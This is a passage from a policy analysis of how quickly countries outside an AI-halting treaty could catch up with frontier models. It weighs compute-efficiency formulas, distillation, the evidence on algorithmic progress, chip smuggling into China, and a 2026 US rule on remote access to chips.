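Some followers have caught up much faster than the formula predicts. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 that appeared in China 93 days later has almost the same capability score from Epoch AI. DeepSeek's model used about 12% as much training compute. With r at 3 and no growth in compute, the formula predicts a delay of 1.9 years. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 slightly outscored Grok 4 less than seven months after Grok 4's release, with about 1% of the estimated compute, while the formula predicts a delay of four years.

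Epoch calls its compute figure for Grok 4 speculative, and the scores are uncertain by several points, but the differences are too large to come only from measurement error. Some leaders probably used their compute less efficiently than the followers did. Followers can also train their models on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation, which saves them work that the leader had to do.

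These examples make catching up look easier than it is because they leave out the many companies that never caught up. DeepSeek and Moonshot also have some of the best AI researchers in the world, and a new national laboratory elsewhere might do much worse. The formula therefore underestimates how fast a highly skilled follower can catch up and may overestimate how fast an ordinary one can.

The formula also treats the non-party's share of compute as fixed at the start, although a government could raise it suddenly by putting all the country's chips to work on one project. It assumes that a non-party can make up any shortage of compute by waiting, although data, engineers or electricity might run out first. It ignores how many copies of a model a country can run. A non-party that matched the parties' best model but could run only a hundredth as many copies would get much less work out of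 it. Finally, it does not allow for secret progress, which could keep the parties from learning that a non-party had caught up until some time afterwards.

### Would progress slow without the leaders?

The estimates of r come from years when the leading companies were spending heavily on research and training ever larger models. A halt would end that work, or at least make much of it illegal in the United States and China.

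*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives some reason to expect a large slowdown. It attributes 88% of the estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to the switch from an older design to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help large models more than small ones, so much of the measured progress may have come from growing compute budgets, which rose about fourfold a year, rather than from a steady supply of new ideas. The estimate extrapolates from experiments to larger models, so it is not conclusive.

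If it is right, r and g are linked. A non-party with no new chips would also gain less from better methods, so its catch-up time would be closer to the 11 years at the top of the table's first column than to the 2.6 years lower down. A non-party whose compute grew quickly would gain from both the extra compute and the better methods. Chip controls would then matter more than the middle of the table suggests.

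Less compute also means fewer experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If limited compute makes research difficult for MiniMax and Zhipu, it would be a greater obstacle for most developers outside the US and China.

Outsiders' models could keep improving for a while without any new discoveries, because outsiders would still be absorbing methods that the leaders had already published. Researchers who left the leading companies could bring unpublished methods with them. Today's models, including the open-weight ones that outsiders would keep, can also do some AI research.

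Ending open releases would also have a limited effect on distillation, because the parties' companies would presumably keep selling access to their existing models, and a non-party could train its own model on the answers. This would help it reach the parties' capability cap, but would help less with exceeding it. The companies could watch for customers who asked suspiciously large numbers of questions, but a determined government could spread its questions over many accounts.

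A slowdown seems likely, but nobody has seen one on this scale. An improvement of 1.5-fold a year is a reasonable guess for an isolated follower with few chips, but it would be unwise to rely on that figure for a large country with growing data centres and experienced researchers.

### Would chip controls hold?

American controls on chip sales to China are the best available test. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. Court cases and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000.

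Much of this trade seems to have passed through Southeast Asia. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A gap this large is hard to explain by the innocent causes that can make trade records differ. American officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026).

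If a third of China's computing power was smuggled, smuggling raised its stock by half. In the formula, a single increase of that size shortens a follower's catch-up time by about four months when r is 3 and the follower gets no other new chips. A leak that let the follower's stock grow by half every year would cut the catch-up time from 4.2 years to 3.1. Controls can therefore fail fairly badly once and still delay a follower, but a permanent smuggling route would remove much of the benefit.

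Chinese companies could also legally avoid the controls by renting chips in other countries. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule intended to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on physical sales (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

The rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip capacity. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Linked data centres count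 as one. The rule also covers a data centre that starts serving such customers after it has received its chips.

At Scher and colleagues' assumed speed, 760 H100s would need about four years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so the threshold is low enough to stop a company from renting a frontier-scale cluster at one site. But the same chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the top limit in the MIRI draft, in about 15 days, so a treaty with limits that low would need a much stricter rule on remote access.

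The rule also requires licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier reports the sale. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said on 20 November that remote access "has been curtailed", but the rule had taken effect only the day before, and existing data centres have 90 days to get a licence. Enforcement will depend partly on whether operators can identify their real customers, who may rent through companies registered elsewhere.

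Even if the rule works, its main target is China, which would be a party to the treaty. Companies in France, Japan or South Korea can still buy large numbers of American chips. To hold back likely non-parties, a treaty would have to extend such controls to these American allies. The November rule also formally removed the controls on exporting model weights that the Biden administration had written in January 2025 and its successor had declined to enforce. A treaty would probably need to restore something like them, since a stolen or transferred frontier model would save a non-party all the catch-up time shown in the table.

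Non-parties would find it very hard to replace imported chips. Epoch AI estimates that even Huawei, which has the Chinese state's support, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 without foreign memory chips. Among likely non-parties, only those already in the chip supply chain, such as Taiwan and South Korea, have industries that could do better soon.

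Smuggling is a more serious weakness, because a route that supplied only part of China's chips could supply a smaller country's entire programme. The 100,000 chips planned for one European gigafactory are less than a sixth of the number that Epoch thinks smugglers brought into China. Cooperation between Washington and Beijing would close some routes, however, and a shipment of that size to a small country would be easier to notice.
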